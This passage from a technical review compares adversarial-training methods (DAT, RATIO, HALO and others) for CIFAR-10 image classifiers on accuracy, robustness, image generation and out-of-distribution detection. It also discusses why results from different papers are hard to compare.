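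The next table compares DAT with other methods on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how closely generated images resemble real ones, and lower is better.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9 | 40.5 | 38.4 |
| Adversarial training | 92.43 | 75.73 | 28.41 |
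| RATIO | 92.23 | 76.25 | 21.96 |
| DAT, 40 steps | 91.92 | 75.75 | 9.12 |
| DAT, 50 steps | 90.72 | 74.65 | 7.57 |

DAT with 40 steps generates far better images than the other methods, and its robust accuracy is no lower than that of adversarial training. Using 50 steps improves the images further but makes the network less accurate.

Yin and colleagues report that DAT, despite its better image generation, is generally worse than RATIO at OOD detection. They first suspected the milder image augmentation they used for the energy term, but the gap remained when they used the same augmentation for both terms. They conclude that the gap comes from the different training objectives, because RATIO trains directly for low confidence on outliers.

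Their theory supports the same conclusion. With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect attacks, training would give every real image an energy score of exactly 0 and every other image 0 or less. So even then, an unfamiliar image could have the same energy score as a familiar one. Unlike a true density, DAT's energy score would also no longer distinguish common images from rare ones.

### Comparing results between papers

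Yin and colleagues' table also casts some doubt on whether RATIO makes labels more robust than adversarial training does. In Augustin and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-50, RATIO-0.5 was 2.9 percentage points more robust than adversarial training with the same budget. With the larger WideResNet in the DAT comparison, the difference was only 0.5 points, and on CIFAR-100 it disappeared, with 47.74% for RATIO and 47.78% for adversarial training. Attacks on outliers may therefore improve label robustness mainly in smaller networks or under particular training settings, and the stronger evidence for RATIO is its detection results.

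HALO's 47.55% robust accuracy can't be compared with DAT's 75.75% because the two figures use different norms. RATIO-0.5, for example, has a robust accuracy of 73.3% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 but 37.7% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. At the same $\ell_\infty$ budget as HALO, the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench reaches 73.71%. That network is much larger than HALO's ResNet-18, so the 26-point gap can't be attributed to robust detection alone. In HALO's own ablation, robust accuracy fell by less than half a point compared with TRADES.

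Detection results are even harder to compare. RATIO's AUROC of 0.843 and HALO's 0.802 both come from OOD→ID attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, but the tests used different norms, detection scores and OOD datasets. Li and colleagues' sharpness-aware defence has an AUROC of 0.948, which isn't comparable with either because it is an average that includes unaltered images.

The same method can score quite differently in different studies. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.843 for ALOE on unaltered images, while the average in Lyons Keenan and colleagues' comparison was 0.765. Both used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, but with different OOD test sets and detection scores. The 0.078 difference is larger than many of the improvements papers report for new methods.
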